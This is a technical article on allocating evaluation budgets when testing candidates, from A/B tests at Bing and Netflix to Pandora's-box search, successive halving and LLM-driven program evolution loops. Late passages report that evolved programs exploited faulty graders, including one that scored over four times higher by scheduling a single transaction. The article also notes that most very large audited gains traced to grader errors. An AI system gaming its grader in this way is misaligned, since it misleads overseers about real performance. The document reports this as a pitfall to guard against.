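Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, give an exact formula for normally distributed effects. Let μ be the average candidate's effect, which is zero or negative, and let *a* = s²/√(s² + σ²/*n*). Then

*f*(*n*) = *a*·φ(μ/*a*) + μ·Φ(μ/*a*),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left. The quantity *a* measures how far a typical test result shifts the candidate's expected effect. It is the selection formula without κ_K.

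Suppose the average effect is −0.5, the spread is 1, the noise from one user has a standard deviation of 10, and there are 1,000 users.

| Candidates | Users each | Gain per candidate | Total gain | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 30% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 24% |
| 25 | 40 | 0.050 | 1.26 | 17% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.022 | 1.09 | 11% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.006 | 0.61 | 5% |

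A company that knew a candidate's true effect would gain 0.198 from it on average. Testing one candidate on all the users yields 92% of that gain, but the company can then test only that candidate. A 40-user test yields about a quarter of the gain, and the company can run 25 of them. If the company could keep only one winner, the second- and third-best candidates would have no value, and the best number to test would be about a dozen, for a gain of about 0.6.

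Sudijono and colleagues prove a theorem that gives the best split for any budget. Let *x*\* be the test size with the highest gain per user, about 39 in the example.

- If the company has fewer than *x*\* users, it should give them all to one candidate.
- If it has more users and plenty of candidates, it should test *N*/*x*\* of them, with *x*\* users each. That is about 26 in the example, and further candidates add nothing.
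- If it has too few candidates for that, it should test them all and divide the users equally.

The first case arises because very small tests are nearly useless when extreme effects are rare. With few users, even a good result is probably luck, so the company rejects the candidate just as it would have without a test. With 30 users, one test gains 0.037, while two tests of 15 users each gain 0.027 in total. A single large test can therefore be better when tails are thin, but only if the budget is small compared with *x*\*.

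If adding users to a test also costs money, the company should enlarge the test until one more user adds as much to *f*(*n*) as that user costs. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues give the example of a retailer that can try an innovation in up to 1,000 shops. The average innovation lowers revenue by 5%, with a spread of 5 points, and a trial in every shop would cost 1% of revenue. The best test uses 110 shops and yields an average profit of 0.16% of revenue. A conventional test, sized to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5% gain, uses about 890 shops and loses about 0.5% of revenue. When a full trial costs only 0.1% of revenue, the best test uses 430 shops and the conventional one does nearly as well.

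The conventional test size ignores the cost of testing and the quality of past innovations, so it can be too small or too large. In practice it has tended to be too large. *Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018) used past data on website designs, display advertisements and mailed catalogues to estimate how widely effects vary. In all three cases, the most profitable test was much smaller than the conventional one.

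### Why fat tails favour many small tests

In some fields, most of the gain comes from a few candidates with very large effects. A distribution has a *fat tail* if the chance of an effect larger than δ falls only as a power of δ, roughly as δ^−α. A smaller α means a fatter tail. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues show that for small tests the curve *f*(*n*) changes shape at α = 3.

1. A company runs small tests and adopts only candidates that measure at least 5 standard errors above average, where a standard error is σ/√*n*.
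2. It almost always catches candidates whose true effect is above 7 standard errors, or 7σ/√*n*.
3. Effects of size δ occur with a frequency proportional to δ^−(α+1). Multiplying by δ and adding up everything above the cut-off gives a total proportional to (7σ/√*n*)^−(α−1).
4. The value of a test is therefore proportional to *n*^((α−1)/2).

When α is below 3, the exponent is below 1, and each extra user adds less than the one before. With α = 2, the value of a test grows as the square root of the number of users, so dividing a budget among 100 candidates gains ten times as much as spending it all on one. With α = 5, the value grows as the square of the number of users, and the same division gains a hundredth as much. This applies only to tests so small that they detect only outliers. In very large tests, an extra user adds little whatever α is, because only candidates with effects near zero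 are still undecided.

If one candidate in a few hundred is far better than the rest, a crude test is enough to find it. Earlier theory, which Radner and Stiglitz formalised in 1984, held that a little information is worth almost nothing. Azevedo and colleagues point out that this result effectively assumes the distribution of candidate quality has no fat tails.

### What the Bing data showed

Azevedo and colleagues estimated the tail from 1,466 A/B tests of changes to Microsoft's Bing search engine. The average test had about 20 million users and ran for 11 days. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. Most changes moved it by a few hundredths of a percent or less, though a 1% improvement would have been worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

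The estimated α for this measure was 1.15, far below 3. A test with 1 million users would have captured 75% of the value of one with 20 million. Testing 20% more candidates with the same number of users would have raised the total gain by an estimated 18.5%. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020), the final version of the paper, reaches the same conclusion. According to the marketing newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing*, the estimated increase in a revised version was 17%, and the best 2% of candidates accounted for 74.8% of past gains.

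These increases are calculated from a fitted model, since Bing didn't try the change. The calculations also assume that the extra candidates would be as good as the existing ones. Azevedo and colleagues have some evidence for this. In some areas, Bing screened out about 20% of candidates before any live test, using measures that seemed to predict live results poorly, so those candidates may have been about as good as the rest.

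The choice of measure could reverse the advice. For two measures of long-run user engagement, the estimated α was about 4, which favours large tests. Engineers considered these measures more important than the short-run ones, but they were so hard to change that most decisions relied on the short-run measures.

Faulty tests can also create outliers that make the tail look fatter than it is. Azevedo and colleagues discarded every test that showed signs of a fault. Designers of AI improvement loops have even more reason to do so, because Zeng and colleagues traced most of the very large gains they audited to errors in the graders. A loop that estimated α from unaudited scores could end up running many small tests in search of big winners, and would then mostly find more grading errors.

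Fat tails also change how much to trust a score, because measured leads should no longer all shrink by the same fraction. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) shows that with Bing's distribution, a modest lead should shrink almost to nothing, while an extreme one should hardly shrink at all. If adopting a change were free, Bing should adopt anything that measures at least 0.47 standard errors above zero. If adoption cost the equivalent of a 0.01% improvement, the threshold would rise to 2.39 standard errors, stricter than the usual 5% significance test. A cost five times higher would raise it only to 3.61.

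### What the Netflix data showed

Sudijono and colleagues fitted normal distributions to past results from three groups of tests at Netflix. In the group they analysed most closely, tests usually had several million users, from a pool of 250 million. If there were no cost per test, the best plan under their model would be to run several orders of magnitude more tests, each with far fewer users.

So small tests can be better than large ones even without fat tails. Netflix's user pool was so much larger than *x*\* that it could be divided among a huge number of tests before any became too small to be useful. Adding candidates kept improving results long after adding users had begun to bring diminishing returns.

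The usual rule for adopting a change also suited the goal poorly. Many companies adopt a change only if one with no effect would produce a result that good less than 5% of the time. For a test with 5 million users, the best threshold was closer to 50%. In simulations, the 5% rule lost up to nearly 80% of the achievable gain. In the 1,000-user example above, the best threshold is about 21% for a 40-user test. It is about 6% for a 10-user test, because a noisier result has to be better to outweigh the expectation that the candidate is harmful.

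These conclusions weaken when each test has a fixed cost for preparing the candidate, setting up the test and reading the results. In the 1,000-user example, a fixed cost of 0.02 per test would reduce the best number of candidates from 26 to about 16. Sudijono and colleagues tried an undisclosed cost that they considered economically significant, then five and ten times that amount. The best number of tests fell, but was still at least several times the number Netflix was running.

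Adopting a change also uses resources, such as engineers' time to maintain it. The 5% rule would be right for Netflix if each adopted change required roughly a year's work by several engineers, which Sudijono and colleagues consider realistic for some changes. It would also be right if the company weighed losses about 60 times as heavily as equal gains.

A looser threshold lets in more slightly harmful changes. Sudijono and colleagues reply that most of these mistakes are small, but they acknowledge that later work may build on a false success and that hardly anyone has studied how much this matters. The problem is probably worse in an improvement loop, because every adopted candidate becomes the starting point for the next round.

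### When candidates are unlimited and results arrive one at a time

In the models so far, the tester fixes the size of every test in advance. A tester who sees results as they arrive can instead abandon a poor candidate after a few observations. Schmit and colleagues studied this option with an endless supply of candidates, all drawn from the same known distribution. They aimed to find one candidate above a chosen quality level with as few observations as possible. The search ends when the probability that the current candidate is below that level is less than a set limit, such as 5%.

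After each observation, the tester accepts the candidate, observes it again, or discards it for a fresh one. The tester should discard a candidate when continuing with it is expected to take more observations than starting over. The best policy therefore has an upper and a lower boundary, both of which depend on how many observations the candidate has had. The tester accepts a candidate above the upper boundary and discards one below the lower boundary. The tester never needs to return to a discarded candidate, because an untested one is at least as promising.

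The lower boundary depends on the expected length of a fresh search, which in turn depends on the boundary, so Schmit and colleagues compute it iteratively. They guess the length of a fresh search, work backwards from a maximum test length to find the best boundary for that guess, and calculate how long a search with that boundary would take. They raise the guess if the calculated length is greater, lower it if it is smaller, and repeat until the two agree.

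They also offer a simpler rule.

1. Estimate roughly how many observations a whole search takes.
2. Work out how good the current candidate would have to look, after that many more observations, to be acceptable.
3. Discard it if its results so far would be implausibly poor for a candidate of that quality.

A test of both policies drew its candidates from the records of 5,721 baseball players. Each player's career batting average counted as his true quality, and a computer simulated his turns at bat one by one. Fixed tests of 1,000 turns needed the most observations per discovery. Stopping them early when a player had clearly succeeded reduced that number a little, but most of the possible reduction came from giving up early on players who looked unpromising. The simple rule did almost as well as the best policy at most quality levels, even though its settings were rough guesses.

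The efficient policies missed most of the players who were good enough. Schmit and colleagues call this the *paradox of power*, where *power* is a test's chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose one candidate in ten is good. A test of 1,000 observations that detects 80% of good candidates finds one per 12,500 observations on average. A test of 100 observations that detects only 20% of them finds one per 5,000, so it is the better choice when there are plenty more candidates to test.

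The missed candidates were mostly those just above the required level. In a search for players who averaged above .270, the chance of discovering a player began to rise sharply only when his average was above .280. Confirming that a .272 hitter qualifies takes so many observations that moving on to a new player is quicker. The policy also gives poor estimates of how good its discoveries are, so a tester who needs accurate estimates should test them again.

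An AI system that can write candidates with very little effort comes close to this model's endless supply, but the other assumptions fit less well. The model requires independent candidates, but a loop's later proposals usually build on earlier ones. It also requires results to arrive one at a time. A test on 500 items can stop after 30, but a four-day battery test offers fewer chances to stop early. When the number of candidates is limited, the tester must also decide which ones to test further. The next section covers methods for this, such as successive halving.

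### What to estimate, and what a better generator changes

To decide how many candidates to test and how thoroughly, a user needs to know the budget, the noise in one evaluation, the fixed cost per test, the average and spread of candidates' true effects, and whether the loop can combine good candidates or must choose between them. For very small tests, the thickness of the tail of the effect distribution also matters.

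Most of this can be estimated from past tests. The average score estimates the average effect, and the variance of the scores minus the noise variance estimates s². Sudijono and colleagues calculate that dividing *N* users among about *N*·s²/σ² tests gives the most precise estimate of s². In the 1,000-user example, that is 10 tests of 100 users each.

The tail is much harder to estimate because it depends on rare events. Even with 1,466 tests from Bing, Azevedo and colleagues warn that one of their rough checks rested on too few extreme results to be reliable. They describe a method by Coey and Cunningham that avoids estimating the distribution directly. It splits each test's users into two random halves and learns to predict one half's result from the other's. The predictions show how much of a measured effect of a given size is real, and therefore how much to shrink a new score.

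A user without past data can plan for the worst case instead. Sudijono and colleagues show that this means dividing the budget equally among all candidates and adopting any with a positive result. In the retailer example, where a full trial costs 1% of revenue, a worst-case rule leads to 187 shops and a profit of 0.11% of revenue, compared with 0.16% for a retailer that knows the distribution.

The average and the spread depend on the generator, so a better generator changes the best split. The table applies the normal formula to the 1,000-user example, in which the loop can keep every good candidate.

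| Change in the generator's candidates | Average effect | Spread | Best number to test | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 1 | 26 | 1.26 |
| Better on average | −0.25 | 1 | 77 | 3.50 |
| More varied | −0.5 | 2 | about 310 | 28 |
| Better on average, less varied | −0.25 | 0.5 | 6 or 7 | 0.16 |

Doubling the spread helps far more than halving the average deficit, because it puts many more candidates well above the incumbent and the tests reject most of the extra bad ones. The generator in the last row produces better candidates on average, but they resemble one another, and the loop gains only an eighth as much from it. A developer who chose a generator by its average score could easily choose the worse one. Sudijono and colleagues likewise suggest that a company that can't raise the average quality of its candidates should make them more varied.

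A fatter tail also favours running more, smaller tests. If α is below 3 and tests have no fixed cost, Azevedo and colleagues' result implies that it is best to test every available candidate. This result and the larger numbers in the table assume that the generator can keep producing candidates of the same quality. If later candidates are worse than earlier ones, or nearly copies of them, the best number to test is lower.

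The estimates also go out of date as the loop succeeds. Each improvement to the incumbent makes the average new candidate worse by comparison, as happened in Hu and Tang's later rounds. If the average effect in the example fell from −0.5 to −1 while the spread stayed at 1, the best number of candidates would drop from 26 to about 10, and the total gain from 1.26 to 0.25.

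## Which candidate to test next, and when to stop

The previous section treated untested candidates as interchangeable, but a searcher often knows something about how they differ. One candidate may be a small, safe change to the incumbent and another a redesign that will probably fail, and their tests may cost different amounts. The number of tests the search needs then depends on the order of testing and on when the search stops.

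### Pandora's box

Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solved the basic version of this problem. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each containing a payoff drawn from a known distribution. The searcher pays to open boxes one at a time, may stop at any point, and keeps only the best payoff found. In an improvement loop, a box is an untested candidate, opening it is a real evaluation, and the payoff is the candidate's quality, measured in the same units as the cost of evaluation.

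Let *X* be a candidate's unknown quality and *c* the cost of testing it. Its *reservation value* *z* is the solution of

E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)] = *c*.

The left side is the average gain from testing the candidate when the searcher already has a payoff of *z* in hand. At that point the gain just covers the cost, so stopping and testing are equally good. Weitzman proved that the best strategy has two rules:

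1. Test the candidate with the highest reservation value.
2. Stop when the best result in hand exceeds the reservation value of every untested candidate.

One candidate is a long shot, worth 10 with probability 0.3, and another is safer, worth 4 with probability 0.9. Each is otherwise worth nothing. For a candidate like these, worth *R* with probability *p*, the equation gives *z* = *R* − *c*/*p*, as long as *z* isn't negative.

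| Cost of a test | *z* of the long shot | *z* of the safer candidate | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 2.9 | Long shot first, the safer one if it fails |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.8 | The same |
| 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Safer one first, the long shot if it fails |
| 3.3 | below 0 | 0.3 | Safer one only |
| 4 | below 0 | below 0 | Test nothing |

The order switches at a cost of 2.7. The long shot stops being worth a test at 3.0, and the safer candidate at 3.6.

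If a test costs 1 and only one test is possible, the safer candidate is the better choice, with an average net payoff of 2.6 against 2.0 for the long shot. If both tests are possible, it is better to start with the long shot. A searcher who starts with the safer candidate always runs both tests, because even after a success, the long shot's 30% chance of gaining 6 more is worth 1.8, which is more than the test costs. Starting with the long shot ends the search after one test 30% of the time, which raises the average net payoff from 3.52 to 3.82. Weitzman acknowledges that the rule can fail when the number of tests is limited.

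The reservation value *z* rises with the spread of a candidate's possible quality. If a test costs 0.1 and a candidate's quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, *z* is 0.90. Doubling the standard deviation raises *z* to 2.51, so the more variable candidate should be tested first even if its mean is 1.6 lower. The severity of bad outcomes doesn't affect *z*, because the searcher can discard bad candidates. In a live trial, though, *c* should include the expected harm to users.

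According to a later result described in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), the value of the whole search is the average of the largest payoff after each candidate's payoff is capped at its reservation value. In the example with a cost of 1, this is 0.3 × 6.67 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 2.89 = 3.82, as before. A designer can use the formula to calculate how much one more candidate would add.

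### When a loop should stop

A generator can always supply another candidate. If new candidates all come from one distribution, they share a reservation value, and the search should continue until a result beats it. This rule assumes that each test measures a candidate exactly. Schmit and colleagues studied an endless supply of candidates with noisy measurements.

In the normal example, the loop should stop once the incumbent is more than 0.90 standard deviations better than the average new candidate. Each success widens that gap. At a gap of one standard deviation, another test gains 0.083 on average but costs 0.1.

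The rule is hard to apply because someone has to decide how much money or time a point of quality is worth. It may also end testing too early, since it counts only a success's own value, whereas in a loop a success also becomes the starting point for later candidates.

### Tests in stages, and other departures from the model

In Weitzman's model, the searcher can't abandon a test halfway. *The Staged Pandora's Box* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extends Weitzman's rule to tests with several stages, such as a training run that pauses at checkpoints. The method works backwards from the last stage, and at each earlier stage it treats the rest of the test as a box with a capped payoff.

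Suppose the long shot's test costs 2 in total, over two stages. The first costs 0.5 and exposes half of such candidates as failures. The second costs 1.5, and the remaining candidates pass it with probability 0.6. The second stage has a reservation value of 10 − 1.5/0.6 = 7.5, which caps the payoff used to value the first stage. The chance of passing both stages is 0.3, so the long shot's reservation value *z* solves 0.3 × (7.5 − *z*) = 0.5, giving *z* = 5.8. Without the option to stop after the first stage, it would be 3.3, so early stages that expose failures make long shots more attractive.

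The extended rule is optimal if the candidates are independent. Vu and colleagues prove that no rule based on each candidate's own prospects is always optimal when testing one candidate also reveals something about others. They construct two problems in which each candidate, considered alone, has the same prospects in both, but the best candidate to test first differs. Candidates in an improvement loop are rarely independent, since many descend from the same parent.

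Other departures from the model's assumptions undermine the rule less. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, shows that reservation values remain optimal for many ways of learning about the alternatives during the search. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, lets the searcher take a box without opening it, which saves a test but risks a disappointing result. This option can change both the order in which boxes are opened and the point at which the search stops. An improvement loop uses the same option when it adopts a change without testing it.

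### Finding the best candidate when scores are noisy

Opening one of Weitzman's boxes reveals its payoff exactly, but when evaluations are noisy, the searcher must also decide how often to test each candidate. *Best-arm identification* studies how to find the best of several candidates from noisy scores. The candidates are called arms, after the levers of slot machines. In the *fixed-confidence* version, the searcher wants to pick the best candidate with a given probability, such as 95%, using as few evaluations as possible.

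As in the earlier formula for resolution, the cost of separating two candidates grows as one over the square of the gap between them, because averaging *n* evaluations reduces the noise only by a factor of √*n*. For more than two candidates, Chen and Li (2016), in *Open Problem*, cite a proof that any reliable method needs a number of evaluations at least proportional to

(1/Δ₂² + 1/Δ₃² + … + 1/Δ_K²) · ln(1/δ),

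where Δ₂ to Δ_K are the gaps between the best candidate and each of the others, and δ is the allowed probability of error. *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (2026) proves, for normally distributed noise, their two conjectures about how much more than this the task really takes.

Suppose the best of five candidates leads the others by 1, 2, 5 and 10 points. The inverse squares of these leads are 1, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, so the closest rival accounts for 77% of their sum. Testing all five equally would waste most of the evaluations spent on the weakest three. Reducing the error rate from 5% to 0.5% takes only 77% more evaluations. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016) derived the ideal share of evaluations for each candidate in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*. Their strategy estimates these shares as results arrive, and the number of evaluations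 it needs approaches the theoretical minimum as the allowed error shrinks.

A loop seldom needs the single best candidate. Most evaluations go to separating near-ties, where a wrong choice loses little. With the noise in the earlier example, detecting a half-point gap would take about 63,000 test items per candidate, and choosing wrongly would lose only that half point. A loop also usually has a fixed budget rather than a required confidence level. *Open Problem* (2023) describes the optimal strategy for a fixed budget as unsolved, so practitioners use simpler methods that work well.

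### Successive halving

*Successive halving* is the best known of these methods. It gives every candidate a short test, discards the worse half, and divides the next share of the budget among the rest, repeating until one is left.

In the earlier pool, true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise variance is 0.1 per item. A loop has 16 candidates from this pool and runs 1,024 item-evaluations in four rounds of 256.

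| Round | Candidates | New items each | Items so far | Noise in each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 7.9 points |
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 48 | 4.6 points |
| 3 | 4 | 64 | 112 | 3.0 points |
| 4 | 2 | 128 | 240 | 2.0 points |

An even split would give each candidate 64 items, while here the two finalists get 240 each. By an approximate calculation, the winner is about 2.0 points better than the pool's average, compared with 1.59 for the even split and 1.66 for the best fixed split, which uses nine candidates.

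The method's weak point is the first round, which eliminates the best of 16 candidates about a third of the time. That candidate is typically only 3.5 points above average, while a score based on 16 items has 7.9 points of noise. A longer first round would make this error rarer but leave less budget for the finalists. The method also relies on early results predicting later ones, so it suits a test made of many separate items better than a battery test in which faults may appear only after 80 charging cycles.

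### Predicting untested candidates

Successive halving uses only a candidate's own test results to assess it, while *Bayesian optimisation* also uses the results of similar candidates. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, usually a *Gaussian process*, which assumes that similar candidates have similar quality. The model predicts each untested candidate's quality with a margin of uncertainty, which is wider for candidates unlike any tested before. A formula called an *acquisition function* combines the prediction and the uncertainty into a score. The searcher tests the candidate with the highest score, updates the model and repeats.

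The most common acquisition function is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. The *knowledge gradient* instead measures how much a test is expected to raise the model's highest prediction for any candidate, so it includes the value of what the test reveals about the other candidates.

Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index*, examine the usual way of accounting for cost, dividing a test's expected improvement by its cost. If all tests cost the same, this method makes the same choices whether a test costs a cent or a million dollars. If costs differ, it can waste the budget on cheap tests of poor candidates, and earlier work showed that the resulting loss has no upper limit.

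They propose using Weitzman's reservation value as the acquisition function, with the model's current predictions as the distribution of *X*. The table compares two candidates, one with a predicted score of 71 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other with a predicted score of 68 and a standard deviation of 5.

| | 71 ± 1 | 68 ± 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement on a best score of 65 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
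| Expected improvement on a best score of 70 | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| Reservation value if a test costs 0.1 points | 71.9 | 76.3 |
| Reservation value if a test costs 2 points | 69.0 | 68.0 |

When the best score so far is 65, expected improvement ranks the safe candidate first whatever the test cost, whereas reservation values rank it first only when the cost is high. When the cost is low, the searcher can try the uncertain candidate first and return to the safe one later. For a fixed budget, the designer multiplies all costs by a constant, which should be larger when the budget is smaller.

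In experiments by Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, the method matched or beat the strongest alternatives on most problems of medium difficulty, and did about as well as the others on very easy and very hard ones. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adds a stopping rule based on the same idea. It usually matched or beat other combinations of acquisition function and stopping rule, judged by solution quality minus total cost. These results are experimental. Weitzman's proof doesn't carry over, because the model is designed to use each test to update its predictions for other candidates.

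### Language models as choosers of the next test

A Gaussian process needs a measure of similarity between candidates, which is easy to define for alloys described by their composition but hard for programs or prompts. A language model can instead read a program and judge whether it looks promising.

*LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota, 2026) compared the two kinds of chooser on four materials problems with known answers. Each method started from one measured material and picked others one at a time until it found the best. The table shows the average number of picks over 25 starting points (1,000 for random choice). The ranges cover five open-weight language models, which chose either from the whole list of candidates or from groups of 20 in a knockout tournament.

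| Method | Kerr rotation (921 alloys) | Coercivity (921 alloys) | Steel strength (312 steels) | Electrostrain (81 ceramics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 462 | 448 | 159 | 40 |
| Gaussian process | 8 | 92 | 43 | 18 |
| Language models, whole list | 23–111 | 195–290 | 44–88 | 14–28 |
| Language models, groups of 20 | 13–22 | 179–469 | 33–82 | 12–20 |

When shown the whole list, every language model beat random choice on every task, but the Gaussian process was clearly better on the two magnetic properties, Kerr rotation and coercivity. No model or format was best throughout. Splitting the list into groups of 20 helped on Kerr rotation but made one model slightly worse than random choice on coercivity. The order of the list also affected the choice. On the steel task, one model hardly ever picked anything beyond the first 100 entries. The datasets had been public for years, so the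 models may have seen some of the answers in training.

Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *What Should an LLM Know?*, used a language model only at the start of the search. They tested this on 49 software-engineering datasets with a budget of 24 evaluations. Given four tested configurations, the model proposed four more, and a simple statistical learner chose the other 16. Giving the model extra knowledge, such as manuals or rules it had written itself, didn't help unless something checked the proposals against that knowledge. A version that checked each proposal against the model's own rules was in the best statistical group on 44 of the 49 datasets, and its model calls cost about half a cent per search.

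The simple learner did well without any language model. In one comparison, the checked version was in the best group on 39 datasets, the simple learner on 32, and a method that combines several prompting sessions on 23. In a separate study of eight tasks, human experts corrected the model's rules, and that version and the simple learner each ranked best on seven.

### What parallel testing loses

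All the methods above gain from seeing one result before choosing the next test, but slow tests often have to run side by side. In the first example, testing the long shot and the safer candidate together at a cost of 1 each gives an average net payoff of 3.52, compared with 3.82 for testing them one at a time. At a cost of 2 each, testing both together gives 1.52, less than the 1.60 from testing the safer candidate alone. Running both at once removes the option of stopping after a success, and that option is worth more when tests are expensive.

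Results from a batch also can't guide the choice of candidates within it. If the searcher takes the 50 candidates with the highest expected improvement, many will be near-copies, and the first result would have made most of the others redundant. Batch methods therefore have to choose candidates that differ from one another.

The time saved by testing in parallel can outweigh all of this. Fifty battery rigs can complete 350 four-day tests in 28 days. A sequential search that needed only a tenth as many tests would take 140 days. Successive halving is a useful compromise because the example above needs only four rounds of decisions, and the tests within each round can run together.

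In a loop, later candidates build on earlier ones, so a single batch loses more. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, measured the loss on three geometry problems, using open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. They divided a fixed number of model calls into generations, each building on the best program so far. The divisions ranged from a single parallel batch of all the programs to one program per generation.

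With 128 calls, the best division into generations beat the single batch by up to 0.12, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. With 512 calls, the advantage was still about 0.12 for one model on the problem of spreading out 16 points, but had fallen to 0.02 for a smaller model. These figures slightly overstate the advantage of multiple generations, because Xing and colleagues picked the best division after seeing the results.

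On circle packing, many combinations of generation number and size worked about equally well. On the 16-point problem, a balance between the two worked best. Xing and colleagues suggest that some problems have one good type of algorithm that the model rarely proposes. A large generation makes that type more likely to appear, and later generations can then refine it.

### Spending fewer evaluations inside a loop

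Several studies from 2026 apply these ideas to loops in which a language model writes the candidates. *EvoAlloc* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to decide how much to test each new program.

1. The allocator reads the new program, its parent's score, the best score so far and the remaining budget.
2. Following a written strategy, it orders a full evaluation, orders a partial one where that is possible, or discards the program.
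3. The system fully evaluates a random 30% of the rejected programs anyway, to find out whether rejecting them was a mistake.
4. After every ten full evaluations, the language model proposes a new strategy. The system compares it with the old one on programs where the two disagree, and adopts the new one if it misses fewer record-breaking programs or, failing that, needs fewer evaluations.

Dai and colleagues tested EvoAlloc on circle packing and on writing programs that help a small language model solve 30 competition mathematics problems. They compared it with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source loop that fully evaluates every valid program. Averaged over five runs, EvoAlloc reached ShinkaEvolve's final score with 59% to 82% fewer full evaluations and 61% to 89% fewer tokens. When both used the same number of full evaluations, EvoAlloc's final scores were 12.0% higher on mathematics and 8.7% higher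 on circle packing. In one circle-packing run, EvoAlloc's search covered 302 programs, while ShinkaEvolve's covered 150.

The written strategy seems to matter. A language model with the same information but no strategy sent most mathematics programs to full evaluation, so it saved little evaluation.

The savings don't count the 50 evaluation records from earlier ShinkaEvolve runs that Dai and colleagues used to write the first strategy. On the mathematics task, a whole run has only 75 full evaluations, so EvoAlloc saves at most about 61. A user without old records would lose most or all of that saving on the first run, though later runs could reuse the strategy. The mathematics scores come from the same 30 problems that guided the search, so the winner's curse inflates them. The comparison of two strategies also ends after only two disagreements.

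Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* because they scored the final results on separate test items. *Scaffold* is another name for an agent's harness. Their method, EvalAlloc (a different system from EvoAlloc), separates guiding the search from choosing the final winner.

During a search with 80 proposals and 300 test items, the method fully evaluates the first 10 scaffolds and uses the results to find items that separate good scaffolds from bad ones. It tests each later scaffold on 60 items, 54 of which are the same for all of them, and a statistical model estimates what each would have scored on all 300. This stage uses 30% of the evaluations that full testing would need. Successive halving then picks the winner in four rounds, reusing every result from the search. By the end of each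 round, the remaining candidates have been tested on a total of 30, 60, 120 and 300 items respectively, and the method keeps the best 30, 15, 8 and 1.

The table shows average test scores over four benchmarks for two loops that generate the scaffolds, with three runs in each setting. Cost is the number of evaluations as a share of the number needed to test every proposal on every item.

| Evaluation method | Score with ShinkaEvolve | Cost | Score with AdaEvolve | Cost |
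|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item | 69.7% | 84% | 70.9% | 99% |
| A random half of the items | 69.1% | 42% | 68.9% | 49% |
| A fifth of the items, then all if promising | 69.5% | 47% | 70.1% | 56% |
| No testing during search, successive halving at the end | 67.8% | 22% | 64.0% | 23% |
| EvalAlloc | 70.8% | 44% | 72.3% | 46% |

EvalAlloc did at least as well as full testing with about half the evaluations. Its lead of about one point is small compared with the variation between runs, so the saving is better established than the improvement. Much of the saving can be had without a special method, since testing on a random half of the items lost only 0.6 to 2 points.

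Choosing informative items contributed most. Replacing them with random shared items lowered the average score by 2.9 points, and skipping the final selection lowered it by 1.7. Paired comparison helped here too. In replays of old searches, scores on shared, informative items correctly ordered 73% of closely matched pairs of scaffolds, compared with 63% when each scaffold had its own random items.

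EvalAlloc sometimes reduced spending by less than it reduced the number of evaluations. With ShinkaEvolve, it used 52% as many evaluations as full testing but 65% as many tokens, because better scaffolds and more informative items tend to use more tokens per evaluation.

### Several runs or one long run

A loop can follow a bad path for a whole run, so a user may do better to start several runs. Xing and colleagues built BaSE, a system that keeps ten runs going and chooses after each model call which run gets the next one. It uses standard *bandit* rules, which favour runs with high scores but sometimes return to neglected ones. BaSE was compared with three published systems that sort their programs into separate groups, called islands. With 512 calls in total, over eight combinations of model and problem, its average score was 12.3% higher than that of the strongest of the three in each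 combination. A simpler baseline, a single run that always builds on its best program so far, beat all three systems in four of the eight combinations, and including it in the comparison reduces BaSE's lead to 8.3%.

Both figures take the best of three bandit rules in each combination. Thompson sampling, the best rule on average, scored 8.4% higher than the single run. Rotating among the ten runs scored 3.2% higher, so more than a third of the gain comes from having several runs. The rest comes from one task, the Heilbronn triangle problem, which asks for points placed so that no three form a very small triangle. Scores on that task varied so much that the advantage could be partly luck. On circle packing, the larger models were already close to the best known result, and the choice of rule made almost no difference.

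Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, studied the choice between more runs and longer runs in more detail. They ran three search methods on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 iterations each, and calculated the expected best score for every smaller combination of run count and run length. The best way to divide the budget depended on its size, the method and the task. With a tenth of the full budget on one scheduling task, the EvoX method did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22.

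Rankings also changed with the number of runs. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, EvoX was the worst of the three methods when each had one run and the best when each had 40. A single run is therefore a poor guide, but the 40-run ranking isn't reliable either, because it compares only the best run of each method, and another 40 runs might produce a different order.

More runs also gave the loops more chances to exploit a faulty grader. On one task, programs were supposed to schedule 100 database transactions, but one program scored more than four times any earlier result by scheduling only one transaction. Two of the 40 runs with that method exploited this flaw. An allocator that moves budget toward the highest scores would have given those two runs even more of the budget.

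### Choosing among finished agents

Successive halving can also help a buyer choose among agents that already exist. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, replayed stored results from 34 agent runs on 48 software-repair tasks. Testing every agent on every task would have cost $5,399.89. Successive halving cost $353.62, or 6.55% as much, and led to an acceptable choice 80% of the time.

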